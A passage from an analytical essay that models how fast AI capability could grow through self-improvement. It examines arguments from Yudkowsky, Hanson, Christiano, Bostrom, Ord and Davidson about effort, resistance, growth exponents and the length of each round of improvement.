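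He replies that genetics limits how small the gains could have become. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to about 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, so very little evolution would have happened if each mutation had brought only a tiny advantage.

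The reply has two gaps. First, its calculation concerns the number of offspring, not intelligence. If people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a small gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring, and Yudkowsky agrees that this would weaken his case. Second, the calculation starts after a useful mutation has appeared. If such mutations became rarer as brains became more complex, improvement could have become much harder even though each successful mutation was still valuable.

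Another problem is that the history may reflect luck. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody exists to notice, so its evolution here does not show that it was easy. Yudkowsky answers that if several very unlikely steps had been necessary, they would usually be spread widely over the history of any planet that got through them all. The interval between *Australopithecus* and modern humans is so short that it probably did not contain several such steps. Luck may have helped evolution produce simpler animals, but it probably does not explain this last stage.

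Extending the argument to AI means comparing evolution with engineers. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find every stage easier, because they can plan ahead and keep a whole design in mind. Evolution, by contrast, has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless. Even so, engineers could still get stuck at a different point than evolution did. Yudkowsky allows that they might need 80 years to build an AI system as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach human level. He would be astonished if they did, because chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain structure, so engineers who can build the simpler brain should have done most of the work already.

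The fossil evidence also stops at the human level, where a takeoff begins. Yudkowsky knows of no reason for intelligence to become sharply harder to improve just beyond the point that humans happened to reach. He also argues that humans reason too badly to be near any limit. Few people, for example, can multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. These are good reasons to think improvement beyond the human level is possible, but they do not show how hard it would be.

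Greater intelligence may also bring less power than the human example suggests. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later post for the same reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

### Many pieces of content or one general method

Yudkowsky's case for rapid improvement depends on finding better general methods of thinking, which would help with almost every task. If intelligence is instead made up of many separate skills, as Hanson believes, general methods would help less, because each skill takes work to acquire. Both include what Hanson calls "lumpy design" among the factors that determine how far one competitor can pull ahead. A design is lumpy to the extent that its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. If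 intelligence is lumpy, a few discoveries could greatly reduce resistance to improvement; otherwise, progress will depend on gradually collecting the pieces.

A better general method can make most improvements to a system much faster and still leave a long wait for the rest. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 pieces of knowledge to do some job, and its developers take a day to add each one. They will need 27 years. If they discover a method that lets the system learn each piece from existing text in a second, it will finish in under three hours. But if 1,000 of the pieces are not written down anywhere, and each still takes a day to discover, the system will need almost three years to acquire them all.

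Yudkowsky's view requires a better method to make nearly all the necessary content easy to acquire, while Hanson's requires enough of it to stay hard to acquire even for a much better learner. Large language models partly support both views. One general training method has given these models knowledge and skills in thousands of subjects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the method depends on an enormous amount of content that people had already produced, so its success is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to acquire knowledge that nobody has yet written down.

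How hard a system is to improve also depends on whether AI systems can share what they learn. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought their designs were so different that a system could learn from a dataset more easily than it could adopt another system's knowledge. He respected Hanson's argument that successful designs might become more alike. If they did, projects could copy content from one another, and resistance to improvement would fall across the field.

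### What evolution was selecting for

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of this debate. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano considers a different inference from evolution, that a modest improvement in an AI system might bring a sudden and enormous gain in power. Chimpanzee and human brains are similar, but only humans built a technological civilisation.

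Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that for most of evolutionary history technological ability made little difference to either. An ability can change abruptly when nothing has been selecting for it. If a breeder selected dogs for thick coats for 100 generations and then began to select for obedience, the dogs might suddenly become much more obedient. The change would result from the breeder's new aim, and would not show that progress in dog breeding is naturally sudden. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase more steadily. He thinks a system at roughly the level of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee if its developers had optimised it for reasoning.

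*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for cultural ability, meaning the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. The other is that AI developers will continually look for whatever makes their systems more capable. The post considers whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One reader answered that there must be such a change, since humans evolved. It is more useful to ask whether AI developers would overlook an equally simple change. They might if they tested for the wrong abilities, and an ability nobody was measuring could then improve suddenly. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for abilities that developers can recognise and test.

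His reply does less to weaken Yudkowsky's claim about how much effort it takes to produce intelligence. If evolution began selecting for general intelligence only recently, it produced human minds in a short time, which suggests that resistance was low. But if the selection was also very strong, the total effort may still have been large. Deciding between these possibilities would require an estimate of how strongly evolution selected for intelligence at each stage, which fossils do not provide.

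*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason why human progress may have been unusually sudden. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do.) A brain learns in billions of steps over one lifetime, while evolution changes the genes only once a generation. When an animal dies, almost everything it has learned is lost. Culture let people keep and build on much of this learning, so progress became far faster without a matching improvement in the brain. AI developers do not start each new system from nothing, so they may have no comparable loss to eliminate.

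Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He accepted that much of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees might come from language, writing and large populations, and that some of these gains might be impossible to repeat. But he thought humans might have achieved only a small part of what sharing knowledge makes possible, since people cannot pass complete skills directly to one another, whereas AI systems might copy both their skills and themselves. He acknowledged that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing, but cited the printing press as a counterexample, because it came long after speech and writing and still seemed to bring even greater gains.

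He admitted that it is hard to tell from growth records alone whether a gain can be repeated, but was "extremely skeptical" that every important threshold has already been crossed. His doubt is reasonable, since humans still lack abilities that would clearly be useful, such as rewriting their own mental procedures. But even if another large gain is possible, it could take a great deal of work to reach.

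## How effort and resistance combine into a growth curve

Suppose each gain in a system's intelligence takes ten times as much work as the one before. Progress will still speed up if each gain lets the system do 20 times as much work in the same time, because the next gain will then take half as long. If the system can do only five times as much, the next gain will take twice as long. The growth curve therefore depends on how both effort and resistance change as intelligence rises. In the formulas below, *I* stands for intelligence, on the assumption that a single number can represent it.

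### Bostrom's two solved cases

Bostrom solves two cases in his fourth chapter. In the first, resistance is constant, all the effort comes from the system, and the system uses all its intelligence to improve itself. Effort then equals *I*, and the ratio becomes:

*rate of change in I = I / k*

Here *k* is the constant resistance. A system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *k* is one year, the system doubles about every eight months and becomes a thousand times as intelligent in seven years. If *k* is one day, the same growth takes a week. Bostrom does not estimate *k*, so the equation gives the shape of the curve but not how fast it rises.

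The second case begins when almost all the effort still comes from outside. Bostrom supposes that this outside effort, *c*, is constant and that the system doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past gains from better chips and software. With constant resistance, constant effort would produce only linear growth. Resistance must therefore be falling, and to produce steady doubling it must halve each time *I* doubles. Bostrom then assumes that it continues to fall in this way as the system starts to contribute effort of its own:

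*rate of change in I = (c + I) / (1/I) = cI + I²*

Before crossover, *cI* is the larger term, and growth is close to exponential. At crossover, *I* equals *c*, so the system improves twice as fast as it would with outside effort alone, and its next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. After crossover, *I²* is the larger term. The system reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom adds that real growth would depart from the formula as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

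In this case, crossover changes growth from roughly exponential to singular. It did not change the kind of growth in the earlier worked example, where resistance was constant and total effort grew by 20 per cent a year throughout. Whether crossover begins a new phase therefore depends on how resistance is changing at the time.

The weak point in the second case is the inference that resistance has been falling. This inference assumes that effort stayed constant while capacity doubled every 18 months, but Bostrom concedes in an endnote that investment in chip factories and the number of people in the industry both rose. If effort also doubled every 18 months, resistance was constant, and if effort doubled every nine months, resistance doubled each time capacity did. The same record of progress is therefore consistent with falling, constant or rising resistance. Bostrom replies that an 18-month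 doubling for a fixed amount of effort may be more plausible once software gains are included. That may be right, but he gives no figures for it, and the singularity in this case depends on that assumption.

He also claims that feedback after crossover produces explosive growth for "a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve". He solves the growth equation for only two shapes, and resistance does not rise in either. He closes with the more modest claim that feedback tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. This is easy to accept, since any useful work the system does adds to the total effort.

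### The growth exponent

Both cases follow from a more general rule. If effort grows in proportion to *I* to the power *a*, and resistance in proportion to *I* to the power *b*, dividing one by the other subtracts the exponents:

*rate of change in I is proportional to I^p, where p = a − b*

Each time *I* doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2^a and resistance by a factor of 2^b, so the speed of improvement changes by a factor of 2^p, where the growth exponent *p* is *a* − *b*. In Bostrom's first case *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *p* is 1. In his second case *b* is −1, so *p* is 2 once the system supplies nearly all the effort.

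The table below shows five resistance curves for a system whose effort equals *I* and whose intelligence starts at 1. One unit of time is how long the system's intelligence would take to double if it kept rising at its starting speed.

| Resistance | *p* | Formula for *I* at time *t* | Time 0.5 | Time 0.9 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* | 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 10 | none (infinite at time 1) |
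| 1 | 1 | e^*t* | 1.65 | 2.46 | 22,026 |
| square root of *I* | 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 36 |
| *I* | 0 | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
| *I*² | −1 | square root of (1 + 2*t*) | 1.41 | 1.67 | 4.6 |

The value of *p* determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so growth is singular. Growth is also singular for any other *p* above 1, although the doublings shorten more gradually when *p* is close to 1. When *p* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is 0.5, each takes about 41 per cent longer than the last, and when *p* is 0, each takes twice as long.

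For values of *p* between 0 and 1, the system improves faster and faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate falls. When *p* is below 0, the absolute speed also falls, though improvement never stops. Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires *p* to be exactly 1. Any growth faster than exponential in this model reaches infinity in a finite time.

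The curves are hard to tell apart at first but differ enormously by time 10. At time 0.5, the system heading for infinity has reached 2 and the one growing linearly has reached 1.5, a gap that a rough measure of intelligence could easily miss.

The table assumes that effort is proportional to intelligence (*a* = 1), but *a* could be lower or higher. Suppose a more capable system contributes by running proportionally more copies, and duplicated work means that their combined effort grows only as the number of copies to the power 0.7. Then *a* is 0.7, and exponential growth would require resistance to fall by about 19 per cent with every doubling of *I*. If each doubling of *I* instead made the copies twice as productive and also allowed the project to run twice as many, effort would grow as *I*² without duplicated work. Growth would then be exponential even if resistance rose in proportion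 to *I*.

One participant in *Superintelligence 6* argued that, because overhangs are one-off events, the case for fast growth must depend on an enormous increase in optimisation power. The formula allows for this, since a high enough *a* can make up for rising resistance, but effort has to outgrow resistance by a full power of *I* just to sustain exponential growth.

### Benthall's model of rising resistance

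Benthall solves a case with rising resistance. Effort consists of a fixed contribution from outside and a contribution from the system that is proportional to *I*. Resistance also has a fixed part and a part proportional to *I*:

*rate of change in I = (mI + c) / (nI + d)*

When *I* is large, the fixed parts *c* and *d* hardly matter, so the speed of improvement approaches *m/n* and growth becomes nearly a straight line. For example, if effort is *I* + 1 and resistance is *I* + 9, the speed is 0.2 when *I* is 1, 0.56 when *I* is 9 and 0.93 when *I* is 99, and it never reaches 1.

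Benthall says the speed approaches its limit from below, but this is true only if *m* × *d* is greater than *n* × *c*. For example, if effort is *I* + 9 and resistance is *I* + 1, the speed falls from 5 when *I* is 1 to 1.8 when *I* is 9, and continues to fall towards 1. Outside researchers provide most of the early progress here, and their fixed contribution achieves less as resistance rises.

He concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion in his model, and therefore much less risk of catastrophe. This conclusion is hasty, because linear growth can be very fast and may begin very late. Suppose effort is *I*, resistance is 1 + *I*/1,000, and time is in years. Resistance hardly changes at first, so growth is nearly exponential. The system reaches 1,000 times its starting intelligence in 7.9 years, compared with 6.9 years if resistance were constant. Its growth then approaches a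 constant rate of 1,000 times its starting intelligence per year. If the system started at human level, most people would say that an explosion had happened by then.

Benthall also writes that Bostrom does not mention that resistance might increase with intelligence. This is wrong, since Bostrom expects emulated brains to become harder to improve after the early gains and allows for a fast takeoff even with moderately increasing resistance. Benthall could fairly have objected that Bostrom never solves an example with increasing resistance.

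When Benthall posted the paper on a forum, one reader replied that he had confused whether self-improvement must stop somewhere with whether it will be rapid near human level. The reader said most people already accept that it must stop but disagree about whether it will be rapid near human level, and a limit far above that level would not prevent this. Another reader agreed with Benthall that resistance cannot stay constant for ever, and compared mould in a fridge with a nuclear explosion. Both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but on very different scales.

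A third reader said that Benthall's argument requires resistance to rise at least linearly with intelligence in the range that matters, and that he had given little support for this. Benthall had argued separately that prediction is hard to improve. Resistance must rise at least linearly to rule out all acceleration, but a slower rise is enough to rule out exponential growth. If resistance rises only as the square root of *I*, the figure at time 10 in the table falls from 22,026 to 36. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive, and one reader observed that this makes "Refuting" an odd word for the paper's title.

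### What Chalmers's premise assumes about *p*

In the formal version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, if one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. If humans can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and the thesis holds as each machine designs the next, every later machine will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before.

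If every generation takes the same time, this chain grows at least exponentially, so the thesis assumes a *p* of 1 or more. With a *p* of 0.5, by contrast, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2.25, 4 and 6.25 after one, two and three units of time, so its growth rate falls from 125 per cent in the first interval to 78 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the third.

But the thesis doesn't include how long each generation takes to build, so we can't infer *p* from it alone. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last but took 10 per cent longer to build, intelligence would grow linearly, as it does when *p* is 0. If each took 10 per cent less time, intelligence would grow without limit in a finite time.

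The proportionality thesis is also stronger than Chalmers needs for his main conclusion that superintelligence will eventually exist. Any value of *p*, even a negative one, allows *I* to pass every finite level if the system has enough time. His example of diminishing returns, in which each percentage gain is half the one before, is harsher because it puts a ceiling on the total gain. For that to happen, resistance would have to become infinite at some finite level of intelligence. Someone could therefore reject the proportionality thesis and still expect superintelligence, though perhaps only after a very long time.

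Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but he thinks a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain larger. He points out that Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that small differences in design ability can have large effects, but it does not directly support the thesis, which concerns how intelligent the product is. Turing's computers were far less intelligent than an average person.

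His other, safer reply is that even if gains in intelligence soon ran out, a large gain in speed could have some of the same effects as an explosion. A system slightly more intelligent than any human but a thousand times as fast could do almost three years of thinking in a day.

### Whether a closed loop must level off or explode

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that once a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, its growth should either level off or explode. Anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, a narrow gap he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole". He thinks steady growth is unlikely because he expects real progress to include bottlenecks, lucky discoveries and sudden insights, and he thinks feedback would amplify even small irregularities.

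Schematic equations are a fair way to test Yudkowsky's claim, because the claim is about how such equations behave. A reader of the sceptical post *Why AI may not foom* said it was "horrifically bad" to use them as if they meant something, which is a reasonable warning about forecasts.

If outside effort doubles every year regardless of what the system does, the system's intelligence *I* settles into doubling every two years when resistance is proportional to *I*, and every four years when resistance is proportional to *I*³. Steady exponential growth is therefore common when effort comes from outside and itself grows exponentially. In a closed loop, where all the effort comes from the system, exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1.

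This weakens an argument from the history of computing. *The Curve of Capability* points out that each doubling of computing power has given chess programs a roughly constant gain in playing strength, and that Go programs began to improve in the same way once they had better search methods. Its other example is chip design, where progress has been fairly steady despite the feedback from engineers using computers to design the next generation of chips. But human engineers and growing investment supplied much of the effort, so the record is weak evidence about a system that no longer needs either.

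However, Yudkowsky's claim that little lies between levelling off and exploding does not follow. For every value of *p* from 0 up to but not including 1, growth continues without becoming exponential. It is linear when *p* is 0 and accelerates at higher values. If a system starts at human level with a speed of 0.5 a year and *p* is 0.5, it takes about 120 years to become a thousand times as intelligent. Bostrom would call this a slow takeoff, and it does not require a finely tuned exponent. Yudkowsky could count all growth with a falling percentage rate as levelling off, but that would include a system that improves faster every year.

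Growth can be nearly exponential over a limited range even if *p* is not very close to 1. With the same starting speed, a thousandfold rise takes about 20 years if *p* is 0.9, 14 years if it is 1 and 10 years if it is 1.1. An observer might reasonably describe all three as steady progress. The next thousandfold rise takes about 40, 14 and 5 years respectively. The range of *p* that gives nearly exponential growth is therefore wide if growth soon reaches a limit, and narrower the longer growth continues.

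Whether feedback amplifies irregularities also depends on *p*. Suppose a lucky discovery makes one system 10 per cent more intelligent than an otherwise identical one. If *p* is 0, the first system reaches 10.1 after nine units of time and the second reaches 10, so the lead shrinks to 1 per cent. If *p* is 1, the lead stays at 10 per cent. If *p* is 2, the second system reaches 10 at time 0.9, when the first is at 110. Feedback therefore increases a percentage lead only if *p* is above 1, so irregular progress is not by itself a reason to expect an explosion.

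A discovery might matter more if it changed *p* itself, by making all later improvements easier. This may be the better version of Yudkowsky's argument, since a *p* that often changed would be unlikely to stay at 1. But if *p* moved back and forth across 1, growth would alternately speed up and slow down, and might still look fairly steady overall.

A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that if progress is too irregular to predict, Yudkowsky cannot know that a soft takeoff is unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is different from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is sound, but the size of the gap alone does not give a probability. Astronomers also know the laws of motion and roughly where an asteroid is, whereas Yudkowsky has no comparable knowledge of which values of *p* are likely.

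Another difficulty is that negative feedback might push growth back towards a steady rate. When a reader raised this possibility, Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than a law of diminishing returns that history had already nearly ruled out. The price of computing power may be one. Bostrom expects extra hardware to become more expensive as digital minds take up a growing share of the world's computers. If AI progress sped up, demand for chips could exceed what factories could make and raise prices, which would slow progress until supply caught up. This could steady growth as long as progress depended on buying more chips, but it would do little to restrain a system that could improve its software without them.

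The case for levelling off depends on how much room for improvement remains. *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program already 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. It also argues that self-improvement through software must run into diminishing returns, because no general method can find the most efficient program for every problem. But a system can improve greatly without finding the best possible program. If the first human-level system were only 0.1 per cent efficient, its efficiency could double almost ten times.

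Separate improvements may also combine into a large gain even if each soon levels off. One reader who replied to Benthall estimated that an AI system could improve itself in around 30 ways, including better hardware, learning methods and code. If each brought only a fivefold gain and all the gains multiplied, the system would improve by a factor of about 10²¹. The total would be far smaller if many of the improvements removed the same bottleneck, because only the first of them would make much difference.

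## How long each round of improvement takes

Bostrom's equations treat improvement as continuous, so any gain in intelligence immediately speeds up further progress. In practice, an AI system that finds a better way to train AI systems gets no benefit from it until someone trains a new system, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that singular growth depends more on how quickly the rounds get shorter than on how much each one achieves.

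### Between exponential and singular growth

Ord begins with continuous models. When the rate of change in *I* is proportional to *I*^*p*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But this is a peculiarity of power laws, and it does not hold for the following rule:

*rate of change in I is proportional to I × log I*

Under this rule the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But *I* always takes the same time to square itself, as in the earlier example of squaring a number every year. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these equally long squarings, so *I* never becomes infinite.

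Growth is singular if the system would reach infinity in a finite time. That time can be calculated by splitting the climb from the present level to infinity into tiny steps, dividing the size of each step by the speed of growth at that level, and adding up the results (an integral). When speed is proportional to *I*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. When speed is proportional to *I* × log *I*, each squaring takes as long as the last, so the total has no limit. When speed is proportional to *I* × (log *I*)², which is slightly steeper, each squaring takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite.

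Ord suggests that the *I* × log *I* rule might arise if *I* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of *I* because they learn from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same rule earlier, partly because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get infinite knowledge from a finite world. Ord concedes that in continuous models the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth out of that range.

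If an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but it could continue like this for ever without becoming singular. Measurements over a limited range of capability can't show whether growth will become singular, because that depends on the speed of growth at every level up to infinity. Ord would still count it as some evidence for an explosion if the speed of improvement rose by a larger percentage than capability did.

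### Rounds that get shorter

Suppose each round of improvement takes a year. By any given date the system has completed a finite number of rounds, and each has added a finite amount, so its capability is finite however fast the gains grow. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If the first round takes a year and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, all of them together take ten years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, passing ten years after about 12,000 rounds.

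Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total
- the gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, of which only the second is singular. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies *I* by 2^*I*. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01, so the rounds shorten very slightly faster, but the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

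Whether a loop ever becomes singular is a poor guide to its speed. If *I* starts at 1, the first loop reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after its fourth round, just over two units of time from the start, a number with 620 digits. Anyone living through this would call it an explosion, although the loop never becomes singular. When the first loop finishes its fourth round, the second has reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost 100 units of time away.

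The theorem also explains why a falling doubling time does not imply singular growth. A system that squares its capability once a year doubles it in less and less time on average, but each round still takes a year.

A delay has the same effect in a continuous model. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from an economic model in which AI does all the research and each doubling of cumulative research input produces about 1.4 doublings in the quality of AI software. With their illustrative figures, software quality reaches infinity in just under 17 months. They then suppose that each improvement contributes to research only after a fixed delay, because developers need time to deploy it. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, software quality eventually squares itself about every 6.4 months.

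The time a round takes may also depend on chance. In a version of their model without the delay, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, though more often as the software gets better. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the date of the singularity is fairly predictable, with a 90 per cent range of 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each doubles the quality of the software, the range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months, because a long wait for one of the first few improvements delays everything after it. They stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

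### A doubling schedule with a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early account of an explosion in which each advance shortens the wait for the next. He assumed that the price of computing power halves every four years while humans do the research. In his model, AI systems that match the whole community of computer scientists double the research workforce, so the price halves every two years. Cheaper computing then allows for more artificial researchers, who cut the price faster still.

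Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if yearly spending could buy the equivalent of the human research community at the starting price. With a hundredth of that spending, they take 21.5 years, less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. Even so, for an intermediate budget that gave a singularity after 11 years, he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold by then.

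Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the schedule matches the one in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. Both conditions of the theorem hold, because the rounds take a finite total time and computing speed rises without limit.

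Now suppose that each round must take at least three months, perhaps because a chip factory cannot switch to a new design any faster. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting value.

| Time | Without a floor | With a floor of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
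| 6 years | – | 8,192 |
| 10 years | – | about 537 million |

The floor makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows exponentially by a factor of 16 a year. Speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but over ten years it still rises far more than the 32-fold increase that the original pace of one doubling every two years would have produced.

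Growth becomes exponential here because every round brings the same percentage gain. With the same floor, growth would become linear if every round added the same amount, and would remain super-exponential if every round squared the speed.

Rounds can produce a singularity without halving in length each time. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it is enough for the tenth generation of machines to be 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth to be 10,000 times as fast, though 10 and 100 times as fast would not be enough. But Ord also lists reasons why neither schedule is practical. Past progress in chips has needed more and more researchers and money, and manufacturers can introduce a new generation only so quickly, especially when it depends on a new production method.

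### The phases of an explosion

Ord considers a floor on the length of each round very likely, because every way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time. If each round also brings a steady percentage gain, he expects growth to change shape three times. Growth is exponential at first, driven by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, the room for improvement runs out and growth levels off.

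A curve that reaches infinity in finite time could fit the super-exponential phase well, then stop fitting as soon as the rounds stopped shortening. Ord does not estimate how long any phase would last. The phase of exponential growth at machine speed also depends on his assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round achieved less than the one before, growth would slow down earlier.

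The curve could also level off well below the limits of intelligence. A system might reach the limit of what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, even if a different technology could go much further. Two intelligence explosions that started differently might therefore end at different levels.

Ord thinks faster progress would be worrying even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve of progress, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company's three-month lead would be equivalent to two and a half years at the old pace. Safety research and government might not speed up as much, which would leave people less time to respond to each advance.

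### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Training is the most obvious reason a round of AI software improvement could take a long time. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name training time and the limited supply of compute for experiments as two major obstacles to a software-only explosion. They reply to the first that developers may be able to make training runs progressively shorter, since better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past.

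Tom Davidson examines this reply in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought. He starts with a model in which training takes no time and AI does all the research. His best guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

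Retraining raises the number of efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six. The first five go into more capable models, which do research twice as fast. Developers use the sixth to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Research and training then both take half as long as before. On this reasoning, progress still accelerates, but takes about 20 per cent longer to do so. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most, because if one doubling had been enough to double the pace, it would raise the number to two.

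The argument depends on developers being able to split training across enough chips to finish it sooner. If they cannot, Davidson says, retraining could slow an explosion much more. He also assumes that research stops while a model trains, which probably overstates the delay, since researchers can work on the next model in the meantime.

His second method, a simple spreadsheet model, gives a much longer delay. The model starts just after AI takes over all AI research, when software efficiency doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to training. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

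| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The lower rows also assume faster software progress at the start. If the first training run takes 100 days, close to the three months Davidson gives for training a leading model in 2025, the explosion takes more than three times as long. He concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or large gains are possible without retraining.

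The two methods disagree because the spreadsheet combines monthly software doublings with training runs as long as those of 2025. In the first method, developers have already been shortening their runs, so training is fast by the time AI takes over research. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if AI takes over research suddenly, which would also give people the least time to prepare.

The spreadsheet probably understates the delay because it adds new training to the total from the original run, so the system improves continuously and never has to wait for a model trained from scratch. This is also why growth in the spreadsheet can reach infinity. If every new model took at least a week to train and nothing else improved the system, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. Progress could still accelerate, as Davidson claims, but his figures in months are better read as the time until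 growth becomes extremely fast.

### Loops that take seconds, months and decades

Training is only one of the loops through which AI could improve AI, and these loops differ greatly in how long they take. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between improving software, improving chip technology and producing more chips. Ord says an AI system might redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the current method of printing the finest patterns on chips could take decades.

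A minimum of a few seconds per round would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion. If each round took one second and brought a lasting gain of 1 per cent, capability would rise more than a quadrillionfold in an hour. The case for slower growth therefore depends on the fastest loops running out of improvements.

Ord expects improvements such as scaffold rewrites to bring diminishing returns because each kind affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find better instructions or a better way to check its work, but it remains the same model. If each rewrite brought half the percentage gain of the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, almost all of the total gain would come in the first ten rewrites.

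Finding better ways to run a model, or training an existing one further, may achieve more. Davidson accepts that such changes could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch, but leaves them out of his estimates. Li and colleagues also say their proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous source of feedback. So the months a training run takes strongly limit the pace of improvement only if most of the possible improvement requires a new model.

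A fast loop can also add to a slow one without replacing it. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and is twice as capable as the last, so that capability grows 16-fold each year. If each new model also allowed a further lasting gain of 20 per cent from better scaffolds, capability would grow about 33-fold each year. Growth would be much faster, but after the first few minutes of each round, further improvement would have to wait for the next model.

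## Whether the two quantities can be measured

The growth curves so far treat intelligence, effort and resistance as numbers, but as Benthall observed, Bostrom gives no units for any of them. Effort is the easiest to measure, at least roughly, in working hours, money or computer time. Intelligence has no agreed scale, which makes resistance hard to measure too. Yudkowsky's bits are a unit, but they measure how rare a result is rather than the intelligence that produced it.

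AI researchers also disagree about what a scale of intelligence should measure. Most tests count how many tasks a system can do. Ord contrasts this with the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Under Chollet's definition, a program that learned chess from a million games may be less intelligent than one that learned from a hundred, even if it wins when they play each other.

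### The charge of circularity

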